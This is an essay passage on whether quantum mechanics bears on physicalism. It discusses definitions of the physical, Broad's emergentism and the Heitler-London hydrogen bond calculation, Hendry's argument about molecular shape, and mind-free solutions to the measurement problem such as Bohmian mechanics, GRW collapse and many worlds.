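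Stoljar does not try to say which kind of theory counts as physical. One suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that physical theories share a family resemblance, with impetus physics, Descartes's physics, Newton's physics and quantum physics as members. Quantum theory therefore counts as physical, but nobody can say whether a theory that included minds would, because nobody has listed the features that make up the resemblance.

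Another approach starts with clear cases of physical objects, such as rocks and planets, and counts a property as physical if it is the sort of property that they or their constituents have. Quantum properties qualify, since a rock consists of atoms whose electrons have spins and entangled states. But if every electron also had a faint experience of its own, experience would qualify too, and physicalism would be true even though the basic constituents of matter had experiences.

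The entry answers that definitions by example always carry some risk. If we define red as the colour of blood and blood turns out to be green, we were wrong about blood, and red is the same colour it always was. Likewise, we chose rocks as our examples because we assumed that they are not mental deep down. This is a fair defence of the method, but the definition seems to depend on the assumption about rocks, so one might as well state it openly.

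### Nothing fundamental is mental

Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, openly define "physical" as "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in a way that is irreducible to anything else. On this definition, a toothache can still be physical, provided that having one consists in something non-mental going on in the brain. The definition does not mention physics, so it does not depend on current or final physics.

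Montero and Papineau use the definition of the physical as the non-mental to defend a well-known argument for physicalism. Its first premise is that every non-mental event, such as the movement of an arm, has non-mental causes if it has any causes. Unless arm movements regularly have two independent sets of causes, anything that moves an arm must itself be non-mental. The evidence for the first premise is that physiologists have spent many decades looking inside living bodies without finding a special mental force. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected that "physiology" is as ambiguous as "physics", because it could mean today's theory or some ideal one. Montero and Papineau answer that physiologists need not have explained every bodily movement. It is enough that they have looked for irreducible mental causes, or at least looked in places where such causes would have shown up, and have found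 none.

Montero and Papineau admit that failing to find something is sometimes poor evidence that it does not exist. Someone who has only visited her cellar in the daytime, for example, has little reason to think there are no bats in it. But they reply that no other sort of investigation has discovered irreducible mental causes either. According to *The Via Negativa* (2010), a critical paper, this inductive support begs the question in favour of physicalism. A dualist who thinks he discovers such causes whenever he decides to raise his arm will probably agree, although Montero and Papineau would say he has discovered that the cause is mental, not that it is irreducible.

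The definition is also too broad. Vitalists believed in a life force that was neither mental nor physical, but if "physical" just means "non-mental", the life force is physical. Wilson combines the two ideas, defining something as physical if current or ideal physics treats it at least approximately accurately and it is not fundamentally mental, which means that it neither has a mind nor gives one to anything else on its own. The reference to physics gives the definition some positive content, and the extra condition excludes souls. On her view, and on Montero and Papineau's, physicalism is false if fundamental physics includes minds.

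Janice Dowell thinks the extra condition is unnecessary. For her, the physical is whatever the ideal science of the world's most fundamental elements contains, provided it fits into a unified pattern of laws. A miracle-working particle would not fit, but a conscious quark might, and then it would be physical. She thinks people resist this only because they find conscious quarks incredible. She can also appeal to Carnap, who attacked Driesch's non-material entelechy because Driesch had given no laws for it, not because it was too much like a mind.

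Wilson answers that we would find plenty of other discoveries just as incredible. Physicists might find particles that trace out fantastically complicated geometric patterns, and no one would count that against physicalism. She does not claim that the concept of the physical excludes minds, since concepts change. Chemists defined acids as containing oxygen until they recognised that hydrochloric acid contains none. She defends the condition on the ground that it distinguishes views that disagree. A physicalist must explain how minds arise from configurations of things that have no minds, while a panpsychist, who believes that mind is present in the basic constituents of the world, need not. If conscious particles count as physical, this disagreement disappears, and so does the mind-body problem.

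One can still object that Wilson settles too much by definition when she excludes fundamental mentality from the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible world whose fundamental properties are both mental and physical, and finds no reason to deny that physicalism is true there. Perhaps the word "physicalism" can be used that broadly. But the people who argue about quantum mechanics and materialism want to know whether mind is among the basic ingredients of the world, as it is in that possible world, and Wilson's definition makes the truth of physicalism depend on the answer.

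It also allows quantum theory to contradict physicalism. The Schrödinger equation and the Born rule do not contradict it, because they contain no term for a mind. An interpretation on which consciousness collapses the quantum state might contradict it, depending on what consciousness is. If consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world, physicalism is false. If being conscious consists in having unconscious particles in a certain arrangement, the collapse law is a law about that arrangement, and the interpretation most resembles Broad's view that complicated wholes obey laws of their own.

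## The hydrogen molecule and the emergentists' claim about chemistry

Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of wholes that obey laws of their own. If he was right, causal closure fails in ordinary chemical reactions, and a critic of physicalism need not mention minds. Broad published his argument in 1925, and two years later the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms hold together. Philosophers still disagree about whether that calculation, and the quantum chemistry that grew out of it, refuted emergentism.

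### Effects that add up and effects that do not

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, Mill held that the joint effect of several causes is normally the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would be if the forces had acted one after the other. He treated chemistry as an exception, because water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill thought that when elements combine, many of the laws that governed them separately stop applying and new laws, which he called heteropathic, replace them. Some of the old laws still hold, since a compound weighs exactly as much as its elements did.

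Mill hoped chemists would find general laws connecting compounds with their elements, so that they would not always have to study each compound separately. He counted John Dalton's law of definite proportions as a start. He was less hopeful about predicting the properties of living things. He wrote that no amount of knowledge about gelatine and fibrin would let someone predict that a tongue made of them could taste.

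Broad asked whether the behaviour of a whole can be deduced from its parts, rather than whether it is their sum. If one tap alone delivers ten litres a minute and another alone delivers eight, the two together may deliver less than eighteen because they may draw on the same pipe. Predicting a whole from its parts therefore requires a law of composition, a rule for how parts behave together, which has to be learned by studying wholes. For clocks, that rule is ordinary mechanics.

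Broad thought chemists had no such rule for silver chloride. They could not work out its properties by studying silver alone and chlorine alone, or even by studying every other compound of the two elements. They had to examine silver chloride itself, because the law connecting it with its elements was, "so far as we know, an unique and ultimate law". The qualification matters because if someone found a general law of composition for atoms, Broad would lose his best example.

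### Two protons and two electrons

A hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron. Let a be the lowest-energy state of an electron around proton A, and b the same state around proton B. When the atoms are far apart, electron 1 may be in a and electron 2 in b, or a(1)b(2) for short. Since all electrons are alike, a(2)b(1) has exactly the same energy. Heitler and London combined the two in the only ways that treat the electrons alike:

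ψ₊ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

ψ₋ = a(1)b(2) − a(2)b(1)

Each also needs a constant in front to make the probabilities add up to 1. Swapping the electrons leaves the symmetric combination ψ₊ unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric combination ψ₋.

Heitler and London then held the protons still at a distance R and worked out the energy of each combination, compared with two separate atoms:

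E₊ = (J + K) / (1 + S²)

E₋ = (J − K) / (1 − S²)

If the result is negative, the atoms lose energy by coming together, so they stick, and if it is positive, they repel. S measures how much a and b overlap, from 0 for distant atoms to 1 for protons in the same place. J is the electrical energy the two atoms would have if electron 1 stayed with proton A and electron 2 with proton B. K, the exchange energy, comes from the cross terms between a(1)b(2) and a(2)b(1), and it vanishes if the state contains only one of them.

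J alone never accounts for more than about half an electronvolt (eV) of binding, where one eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The symmetric combination has its lowest energy when the protons are 0.87 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). At that distance S² is about 0.47, J is −0.45 eV and K is −4.19 eV. E₊ is therefore −4.64/1.47, or about −3.2 eV, and E₋ is 3.74/0.53, or about +7 eV. The symmetric combination binds, and most of the binding comes from K. The antisymmetric combination repels at every distance.

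The calculation includes only the electrons' kinetic energy and the electrical attraction and repulsion between the four particles, so the effect of K, which physicists sometimes call an exchange force, is not a new force. Halfway between the protons, the symmetric combination has about 15 per cent more electron density than two overlapping atoms would have, and the antisymmetric one has about 40 per cent less. Textbooks usually say that the extra negative charge in the symmetric combination holds the protons together. The chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, notes that a rival school explains the bond mainly by the electrons' kinetic energy.

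The electrons' spins determine which combination two atoms can form. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle requires the complete state of two electrons to change sign when they are swapped. The symmetric combination does not change sign, so its spin state must. The only spin state that does is (up·down − down·up)/√2, the standard example of entanglement. The two electrons that bind a hydrogen molecule are therefore entangled.

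Heitler and London also considered helium. Two helium atoms have an attractive combination too, but *Majorana, Pauling and the quantum theory of the chemical bond* (2013) explains that it violates the exclusion principle. Only the repulsive combination is left, so the atoms form no stable molecule. Broad would have expected chemists to learn this by experiment.

The 1927 calculation gave only about two-thirds of the measured binding energy. *Molecular Chemistry for Dark Matter* (2021) attributes the shortfall to the states a and b, which describe separate atoms and fit a tightly bound molecule badly. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge built a better wave function with 13 terms that took the distance between the electrons into account, and varied it to find the lowest energy. A lower energy is always a better estimate, because no trial wave function can have an energy below the true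 minimum. The work took them most of a year. *Personal computer realizations for two classics of quantum chemistry* describes a repetition of the calculation that took about ten hours.

| | Binding energy (eV) | Distance between protons (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| J alone | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Heitler and London's method | 3.2 | 0.87 |
| James and Coolidge's method | 4.71 | 0.74 |
| Measured | 4.74 | 0.74 |

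Older accounts give 0.80 Å for Heitler and London's bond length, and 0.87 Å is what their formula gives when one evaluates it exactly.

The measured 4.74 eV is the depth of the energy curve at its lowest point. A real molecule always vibrates a little, so pulling it apart takes only about 4.48 eV. Cheng, Hussels, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule at 10⁻⁹ accuracy*, determined this energy to about one part in a billion. They report that physicists have improved its accuracy ten-million-fold in almost a century. Hölsch, Beyer, Salumbides and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies*, refined the value, and theory and experiment now agree to about a part in a billion. To match that precision, theorists had to include the motion of the protons, relativity and the quantum theory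 of the electromagnetic field.

Heitler and London calculated the bond in the hydrogen molecule from the masses and charges of the particles, the law of electrical force, the Schrödinger equation and the exclusion principle. Physicists had learnt all of these from other systems, so nobody needed to examine hydrogen gas first. Broad thought nobody could do this for a compound. The recipe is a general law of composition that also applies to silver chloride, whose Hamiltonian likewise consists of a kinetic term for each particle and an electrical term for each pair.

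This isn't Mill's law, though, because the joint state of the electrons is not the sum of a state for each, even though their electrical energies add up pair by pair. Hydrogen molecules are therefore still an exception to Mill's Composition of Causes, although Broad's standard counts them as mechanical, just as it does clocks.

### Whether quantum mechanics ended emergentism

Brian McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argued that British emergentism was coherent but false. On his reading, emergentists believed in configurational forces, which act only when particles have the right arrangement. Such forces could have existed, but physicists explained chemical bonds without them. He thinks emergentism fell because of this and later scientific advances, not because of any philosophical mistake.

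McLaughlin makes a historical claim about why philosophers gave up emergentism and a scientific claim that it is false. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, reject the historical claim and set the scientific one aside. They point out that philosophers attacked emergentism severely from the 1920s on. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that either emergent properties depend so closely on the parts that they are nothing new, or they are so independent that the emergentist is really a dualist. Jaegwon Kim later developed a similar dilemma in his exclusion argument. Emergentists had also invited ridicule by insisting that emergence has no explanation. Samuel Alexander recommended accepting it with "natural piety". The Vienna Circle and its allies, who hoped to unify the sciences, had no patience with that.

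Hilbert and Sartenaer also found that most people at the time thought quantum theory helped emergentism. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory in 1926 among the signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence, and the South African statesman Jan Smuts told the British Association in 1931 that an electron inside an atom "is no longer a distinct electron". Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that has no explanation. For the opposite view, McLaughlin cites only two later philosophers, Herbert Feigl and Ernest Nagel, and neither says that quantum mechanics brought emergentism down.

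This is good evidence about what people thought in the 1930s, but it does not make Wheeler or Smuts right about the physics. An electron in a molecule can lack a separate state even though the Schrödinger equation fixes everything the molecule does. Nagel, more usefully, observed that the thermal properties of solids are sums of the properties of their parts according to quantum theory but not according to classical theory. Whether a property looks emergent depends on which theory of the parts one uses, and Broad did not have the right theory in 1925.

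Scerri (2006), in *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, finds faults in McLaughlin's science. Chemists did not need quantum mechanics to attribute bonds to electrons. Scerri's later commentary recounts that in 1916 Walther Kossel proposed that electrons move from one atom to another, and Gilbert Lewis proposed that atoms share them. Broad could have accepted both explanations and still believed that each compound has its own law. Calculations as good as those for hydrogen are also out of reach for most molecules. The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry notes that chemists calibrate many models of larger molecules with assumptions taken from chemistry, and critics of reduction say that these models are only loosely connected to the exact Schrödinger equation.

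These objections count against the claim that physicists have already reduced chemistry to physics, but they count much less in favour of emergence. Hendry himself accepts that a failure caused by approximations would be evidence about our theories, not about what molecules are. Scerri thinks the burden of proof lies with emergentists. If silver chloride were emergent, refining the calculations would at some point stop improving the results, which would settle on a wrong answer. This has not happened with hydrogen, even at the ninth decimal place.

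### How a molecule gets its shape

Hendry's main argument does not depend on how hard the calculations are. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas, both have the formula C₂H₆O. In ethanol the oxygen atom sits between a carbon atom and a hydrogen atom, and in dimethyl ether it sits between the two carbons. Both molecules consist of the same nine nuclei and 26 electrons. A molecule's exact Hamiltonian depends only on its particles and the forces between them, so ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same Hamiltonian even though their structures differ.

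Chemists can distinguish ethanol from other molecules made of the same atoms because they use the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. Even the lightest nucleus is more than 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, so they treat the nuclei as fixed and calculate only what the electrons do. If they fix the nuclei in the positions they have in ethanol, the calculation gives the properties of ethanol. But they have then assumed the molecule's shape, not calculated it. Heitler and London also fixed the protons in their hydrogen calculation. This mattered less, because the shape of a two-atom molecule is just the distance between its nuclei, and they found that distance by looking for the lowest energy.

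Hendry concludes that molecular structure is emergent. He contrasts the resultant Hamiltonian, which contains only the particles and the forces between them, with a configurational Hamiltonian, which already includes the structure. He thinks the structure of the whole molecule influences its electrons and nuclei, an influence philosophers call downward causation. According to *Is chemistry supervenient on physics?* (2015), he denies that chemistry supervenes on fundamental physics. If he is right, physicalism is false even if consciousness has a physical explanation.

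We cannot simply attribute the difference between ethanol and dimethyl ether to the state of the particles rather than the law, as we do with the number of planets. Newton's law of gravitation does not determine how many planets the sun has, and nobody thinks that makes the solar system emergent. But the Hamiltonian treats all directions in space alike, so the lowest-energy state of an isolated C₂H₆O molecule has no preferred direction and does not put each nucleus in its own place. The exact theory does not give a set of shapes from which the chemist need only pick one.

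Hendry's conclusion still goes further than his evidence. He argues that the quantum description fixes a molecule's structure only with added assumptions. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* objects that even if the quantum facts at one time do not fix those at the next, it does not follow that chemical facts fix them. Scerri adds that Hendry has not identified a configurational Hamiltonian for any of his examples.

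Scerri proposes instead that a newly formed C₂H₆O molecule is in a superposition of both structures. Collisions with its surroundings then cause decoherence, in which the parts of a superposition stop interfering with one another, typically within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert have worked this idea out in detail, and argue that the problem of molecular shape is the measurement problem. A pointer on a laboratory instrument should also end up in a superposition of positions. Physicists need to explain why we see it in only one, and that explanation should also work for nuclei.

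Franklin and Seifert seem to be right that chemistry adds no new difficulty here. But their reply still needs a solution to the measurement problem, since decoherence alone does not explain why only one structure remains. If the right solution involves only physical processes, the shapes of molecules are physical facts. If it requires conscious observers, physicalism has a problem, but the same problem arises for pointers and cats, so molecules are no extra evidence against physicalism. In either case, a molecule's shape may depend partly on its surroundings, which a physicalist can accept because the surroundings are physical too.

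### Present-day emergentists

Strong emergentists need a whole to act on its own constituents, which *How causal is "circular causality"?* gives as the disputed case of downward causation. Nobody disputes that large things can affect small ones, as when a stone breaks a window and the molecular bonds in the glass. The chemical bond was supposed to be the model for a whole acting on its constituents, but the calculation for hydrogen contains no such action. Strong emergentists therefore now look for examples mostly in life and consciousness, where calculations are much harder.

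Weak emergentists don't need to posit new powers. They can call the bond in hydrogen emergent because neither atom has it alone, and still accept all of Heitler and London's calculation. Hilbert and Sartenaer regard this as one standard way of avoiding Kim's dilemma, but its drawback is that emergent properties are then everywhere and pose no challenge to physicalism.

The Argentine physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge called himself an emergentist materialist. He held that only material things exist, but that they form levels, such as the living and the social, with properties that their components lack. In *Quantum Mechanics and Inclusive Materialism*, Javier Pérez-Jara (2024) defends a version of this view in which to be material is to have energy. Quantum fields have energy, and he argues that spacetime does too. He holds that minds are activities of nervous systems, and that a disembodied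 mind that moved matter would violate the conservation of energy. But he rejects physicalism because he thinks it cannot account for organisms and societies.

Pérez-Jara shows that one can be a materialist without believing that physics explains everything, and his definition of materialism, unlike many, excludes souls. It is less clear what he means by rejecting physicalism. If he means only that nobody could derive the French Revolution from quantum field theory, most physicalists would agree. If he means that two worlds could have exactly the same physical history but different revolutions, he is a strong emergentist and needs to give an example. He also calls quantum events deterministic because they obey laws, while granting that the same starting conditions can lead to different results, which Laplace would have called indeterminism.

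### Quantum wholes and Aristotle

Some Christian philosophers think that quantum mechanics supports hylomorphism, Aristotle's view that every material thing consists of matter and a form that makes it the kind of thing it is. A heart, for example, is a heart because of its role in a living animal. In *Knowing Nature*, Robert Koons uses this view against what he calls micro-physicalism, the claim that material reality consists only of the independent natures of the smallest particles and their relations in space and time. He points out that the particles in an entangled system do not have independent states, and he takes this to mean that the whole comes before its parts. He concludes that large things can be as fundamental as small ones and can have causal powers of their own.

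If quantum states describe real features of the world, even the two electrons in a hydrogen molecule are a counterexample to micro-physicalism as Koons defines it. They are not a counterexample to physicalism, since joint states are physical facts too. Koons also moves from entangled pairs to a different kind of whole, such as a horse with powers that do not come from its particles. An entangled pair has a quantum state that obeys the Schrödinger equation. Such a horse would have to depart from that equation, and entanglement gives no reason to believe that horses do.

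In *Fundamental Physics and Middle-Sized Dry Goods*, the philosopher of physics Hans Halvorson (2025) agrees with the hylomorphists that trees and horses are as real as electrons, and he thinks the urge to reduce everything to fundamental physics is closer to religion than to science. But he rejects their argument. When physicists cannot derive something from their theories, he would sooner conclude that the theories are wrong, that nobody has tried hard enough, or that we are describing the thing in terms that physics cannot handle. He thinks that positing a new layer of reality instead comes close to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever scientists have not yet explained. This criticism applies to Hendry's argument about molecular shape at least as well as it does to Koons's.

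Halvorson also examines a theory by the physicist George Ellis that appeals to hylomorphists. Ellis supposes that large objects such as heat baths collapse the quantum states of small ones. Halvorson asks whether a cat is itself a quantum object. If it is, it should have superpositions of being alive and dead. If it is not, Ellis has to explain where quantum mechanics stops applying, and Halvorson thinks Ellis has no satisfactory answer.

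Halvorson prefers what he calls semantic anti-reductionism. We describe the world as creatures living among middle-sized things, and he bets that a final catalogue of the world that left out such things would be of no use to us. For example, leaves can lie on a lawn both because the wind blew them there and because the owner decided not to rake, and a physicalist can accept both explanations.

### Whether an emergentist is a materialist

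Broad based only part of his emergentism on chemistry. He offered the case of silver chloride tentatively, but he claimed to have settled the question for colours, smells and other sensory qualities. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. Broad argued that the archangel might deduce how ammonia behaves, including what it does to the nerves in a human nose, but could not deduce what ammonia smells like. He called the extra laws that connect physical structure with such qualities trans-physical.

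Quantum chemistry has made it much more believable that a molecule's structure can be deduced from physics, but it has no bearing on whether its smell can be. Heitler and London calculated the hydrogen molecule's binding energy and bond length, and no improvement on their method would yield a smell. McLaughlin has good grounds for saying that chemical properties are not emergent, and Hendry's argument does not change that unless the measurement problem has a solution specific to chemistry. Broad's argument about the smell of ammonia is about consciousness, and he could have made it even if atoms had obeyed Newton's laws.

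An emergentist who thinks that all minds are activities of material things is a materialist in the older, looser sense, though not a physicalist, and quantum mechanics gives her no reason to change her mind on either point. But emergentism alone does not commit a philosopher to materialism. An emergentist holds that certain purely material wholes have new powers, so she can still believe in souls or gods elsewhere. Koons, for instance, thinks that living human beings are completely material and also that Thomas Aquinas argued convincingly that the human soul can survive the body's death.

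## The measurement problem and the theories that solve it without minds

Whether a molecule's shape or a pointer's position is a problem for physicalists depends on how one solves the measurement problem. The textbook collapse rule uses the word "measurement" without defining it. Several theories leave the word out of the basic laws without replacing it with anything mental. A physicalist can accept any of them, though each would change her idea of what the physical world is like.

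### From an electron to a belief

Butterfield derives the problem by dropping the collapse rule and following the Schrödinger equation into an observer's brain. In Butterfield's example, measuring an electron's momentum always gives 1 unit or 2 units. Write "one" for the state of an electron that is certain to show 1 unit, and "two" for the state of an electron that is certain to show 2. The apparatus has a pointer, which starts in the state "ready". If the apparatus works, the Schrödinger equation must give these results:

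one·ready → one·reads1

two·ready → two·reads2

Now let the electron start in the superposition (one + two)/√2. The equation is linear, so each half of the sum evolves as it would alone:

(one + two)·ready/√2 → (one·reads1 + two·reads2)/√2

The electron and the pointer are now entangled. The pointer is in neither the state reads1 nor the state reads2, and each reading has a probability of one half.

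One might hope that the pointer settles when someone looks at it. But Butterfield's observer, Anna, has a brain made of atoms, so he assigns quantum states to it too. Her brain is in the state "alert" before she looks, and in "believes1" or "believes2" after she has read a definite dial. By linearity again,

(one + two)·ready·alert/√2 → (one·reads1·believes1 + two·reads2·believes2)/√2

Anna is now in a superposition of being sure the pointer points one way and being sure it points another, so she has no definite belief about it. This is different from being unsure, which would be a third brain state. Nobody has ever noticed being in such a superposition. Including the air in the room and the light entering her eyes makes each term of the sum longer, and decoherence stops the two terms from interfering with each other, but both terms remain.

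The conflict comes from five assumptions:

- The quantum state is the whole truth about a thing, so a quantity has a definite value only when the state gives one value a probability of 1.
- Everything, including pointers and brains, obeys the Schrödinger equation at all times.
- The apparatus and Anna are reliable when the electron has a definite momentum.
- Each belief Anna can have about the pointer corresponds to a quantum state of her brain.
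- When the measurement is over, the pointer has one position and Anna has one belief.

These assumptions cannot all be true. Nobody wants to deny that the apparatus is reliable, because physicists would then have no evidence for quantum theory. A dualist might deny that beliefs correspond to brain states, but that would not give the pointer a position. The theories that solve the problem without minds therefore deny one of the other three. Louis de Broglie and David Bohm held that the quantum state leaves something out. Collapse theorists hold that the Schrödinger equation is only approximately true. Hugh Everett held that both readings occur and that there are two Annas afterwards.

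De Broglie and Bohm's theory and the physical collapse theories give the pointer a definite position. Other theories explain only why it seems to Anna to have one. Butterfield expects the threat to physicalism to come from these other theories, because they require something odd to happen in the link between brain and mind.

### Particles guided by a wave

De Broglie proposed his theory in 1927, and Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. Matter consists of point particles that have positions at all times, whether or not anyone measures them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, the wave function is only part of the description of a system, and the actual positions complete it. For particles without spin, the two laws are

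iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

dXₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ)

The first is the Schrödinger equation, which now holds without exception. The second, the guiding equation, gives the velocity of particle k, whose mass is mₖ and whose position is Xₖ. The wave function Ψ assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement of all the particles. The right-hand side measures how quickly the phase of that number changes as particle k alone is moved, starting from the particles' actual arrangement. (Im means the imaginary part.)

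In Anna's case the wave function still becomes a sum of two terms, one concentrated on arrangements in which the pointer is at 1 and the other on arrangements in which it is at 2. But the pointer's particles are in only one place. If they are at 1, the other term is practically zero there, so it no longer affects how anything moves, and physicists can ignore it as if the state had collapsed. Anna's brain also has a definite arrangement, so she has one belief.

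The theory is deterministic, but nobody could use it to predict the result. Allori and Bricmont (2025) explain why in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*. If particles are distributed according to |Ψ|² at one time, the two laws keep them distributed that way at all later times, so the theory reproduces the Born rule. To learn more about a particle's position than this distribution gives, an experimenter would need an instrument that did not itself have the distribution, just as a thermometer is useful only if it starts out of equilibrium with the patient. If everything has the distribution, no such instrument exists. Laplace's all-knowing intellect could still predict everything, because it would not have to measure anything.

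Bohm's particles have definite positions and move deterministically, as Laplace's do, but the theory does not restore the rest of mechanism. A momentum measurement does not usually reveal a momentum that the particle already had, because the result also depends on the apparatus. In the simplest version of the theory, the electron in a hydrogen atom at its lowest energy stands still, although a measurement of its momentum will generally give a value other than zero. Each particle's velocity can also depend on the positions of all the others at that moment, however far away they are, so the theory does not meet Broad's condition that particles influence one another in pairs.

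A physicalist can accept all this. The physical facts are the wave function and the positions of the particles. The laws allow those facts to determine every fact about Anna, though the theory does not show that they do. Allori and Bricmont concede that no physical theory could close the gap between an account of a bat's brain and what it is like to be a bat.

### Spontaneous collapse

Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a change to the Schrödinger equation in 1986. In their theory, GRW, each particle occasionally undergoes a random "hit", which multiplies the wave function by a narrow bell curve centred on some place. The centre is more likely to be where |Ψ|² is large, so the Born rule very nearly holds. A single particle is hit only about once in several hundred million years, so atoms behave almost exactly as standard quantum theory predicts.

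A pointer has something like 10²³ particles, and some of them have hits all the time. Suppose that its state is a superposition of being here and being there:

(here₁·here₂·…·hereₙ + there₁·there₂·…·thereₙ)/√2

If particle 1 has a hit centred on "here", the second term shrinks almost to nothing because it contains there₁. This effectively leaves all the other particles "here" too. A later version, continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), replaces the separate hits with a constant random jitter. Butterfield estimates that a large object then collapses in about a billionth of a second, so a cat would be in a superposition of alive and dead only for an instant.

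A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so the unwanted term becomes tiny without vanishing. Collapse theorists must therefore also relax the rule about definite values and say that a pointer is at 1 when nearly all of its state is there. They disagree about whether the world is made of the wave function, of matter spread through ordinary space with a density that the wave function fixes, or of the hits themselves. On all these accounts the laws are indeterministic, but the physical state fixes the chances, so causal closure still holds.

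These theories make different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments could refute them. *Generalizations of Quantum Mechanics* treats CSL and pilot-wave theory, another name for de Broglie and Bohm's theory, as the two best-developed realistic models that might lead to new physics. CSL adds some new constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories* calls the existing models phenomenological, meaning that physicists chose the constants to fit observations rather than deriving them from a deeper theory.

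The hits also add a little energy to matter, which weakens a popular argument for physicalism. Daniel Dennett and others have argued that an immaterial mind could not move an arm without violating the conservation of energy. Butterfield points out that CSL violates it too, and that physicists seriously questioned the principle twice while developing quantum theory. A physicalist who accepts CSL cannot use conservation of energy to rule out souls, but she can still argue that nobody has found any sign of energy coming from them.

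Indeterministic laws are not enough to give us free will if it requires control over what we do. Some people have hoped that such laws would make room for free will, which Cousin's spiritualism required. Allori and Bricmont imagine a writer who has a 40 per cent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of typing another. Her future is open, but she has no more control over which sentence she types than she would if the laws were deterministic.

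### Collapse in the retina

The philosopher David Albert and the physicist Lev Vaidman objected that collapse in GRW depends on large numbers of particles, while some measurements involve very few. An electron that strikes a fluorescent screen excites only about ten atoms, each of which gives off one photon, and a person can see a spot that faint. Nothing on the screen or in the light seems large enough to make the state collapse, but people always see the spot in one place.

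Defenders of GRW replied by calculating that when a nerve cell fires, enough ions move far enough to make collapse overwhelmingly likely within about a hundredth of a second. The state therefore collapses in Anna's retina or nerves. Until then the spot has no definite place, even though the theory was meant to give ordinary objects definite places without help from observers.

Butterfield thinks this should surprise physicalists. Neuroscientists have explained a great deal about perception with a chemistry that treats molecules as balls joined by rods, so a physicalist would naturally expect superpositions to have disappeared long before a signal reaches the nerves, which would let her leave quantum theory to physicists. If GRW is right, she could be wrong about that, in which case the physical facts that fix what Anna sees include a collapse inside Anna's body.

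But it does not refute physicalism, because the collapse happens in the retina for an entirely physical reason. The retina is the first place in the chain where enough particles move. If human eyes responded only to millions of photons, or if Anna learned the result by hearing it or reading it in print, the state would collapse outside her head. A camera would also collapse the state if the light moved enough charge inside it. Roger Penrose's theory, in which gravity causes collapse, is also physical but gives the brain a larger role.

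### Many worlds

Everett proposed in 1957 to keep the Schrödinger equation and add nothing. The last equation in Anna's case is then correct, and both of its terms describe something real. One term contains an Anna who sees the pointer at 1, and the other contains an Anna who sees it at 2. Decoherence stops the two terms from affecting each other, so they behave as separate worlds. These worlds are patterns in one wave function, and nobody can count them exactly, because decoherence happens by degrees.

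Albert observed that linearity helps to explain why neither Anna notices anything odd. If someone asked her whether she has a definite belief about the pointer, without asking which, she would answer yes in both the state believes1 and the state believes2. By linearity, a superposition of the two must therefore evolve into a state in which she is certain to answer yes.

The theory is deterministic, since it has only the Schrödinger equation. The meaning of the Born rule is less clear. Suppose the rule gives "up" a 90 per cent chance and "down" a 10 per cent chance. According to Everett both will happen, so it is unclear what the 90 per cent is a chance of. Counting the two results would give each a chance of one half. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational person who knew she was about to branch would have to bet as though the Born rule gave ordinary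 chances. Critics reply that Deutsch and Wallace's rules for rational betting already assume this.

Many worlds fits physicalism well. Two universes with the same wave function would contain the same Annas with the same beliefs, and minds play no special role. But it does not fit the idea that matter consists of things in places. The wave function of N particles is spread over a space of 3N dimensions, not the three in which we see tables. Allori and Bricmont report that de Broglie found it paradoxical to build this space from the coordinates of points that do not exist. Albert and the philosopher Alyssa Ney have independently argued that one can take the high-dimensional space to be the real one. Other supporters of Everett think that ordinary space and its contents are real patterns in the wave function, as waves are real patterns in water.

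### Theories that treat the state as information or as a relation

Some physicists deny that the quantum state describes the electron in the way these theories assume, and their views are often said to make reality depend on the mind. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics (2026)* separates several questions combined in this charge, including whether a system has a real state independently of any observer, whether an apparatus can make a measurement with nobody present, and whether the result holds for everyone or only for the observer who obtained it.

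The Copenhagen interpretation is named after Niels Bohr's institute, and its supporters do not all hold the same view. Bohr thought that physicists must describe their instruments in the terms of classical physics, and that an electron shows its wave-like or its particle-like features only in an experiment suited to one or the other. An instrument can be unattended, so in Bohr's view the electron's features depend on apparatus and not on minds. Heisenberg wrote that it is meaningless to speak of a particle's position and velocity more precisely than his uncertainty principle allows. A physicist who stops there has declined to describe the electron, but has not said that it exists only in our minds.

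Some physicists have gone further than the Copenhagen view that quantum theory gives only the results of measurements. Bernard d'Espagnat wrote in 1979 that quantum mechanics conflicts with the doctrine that objects exist independently of human consciousness, and David Mermin wrote that the moon "is demonstrably not there when nobody looks".

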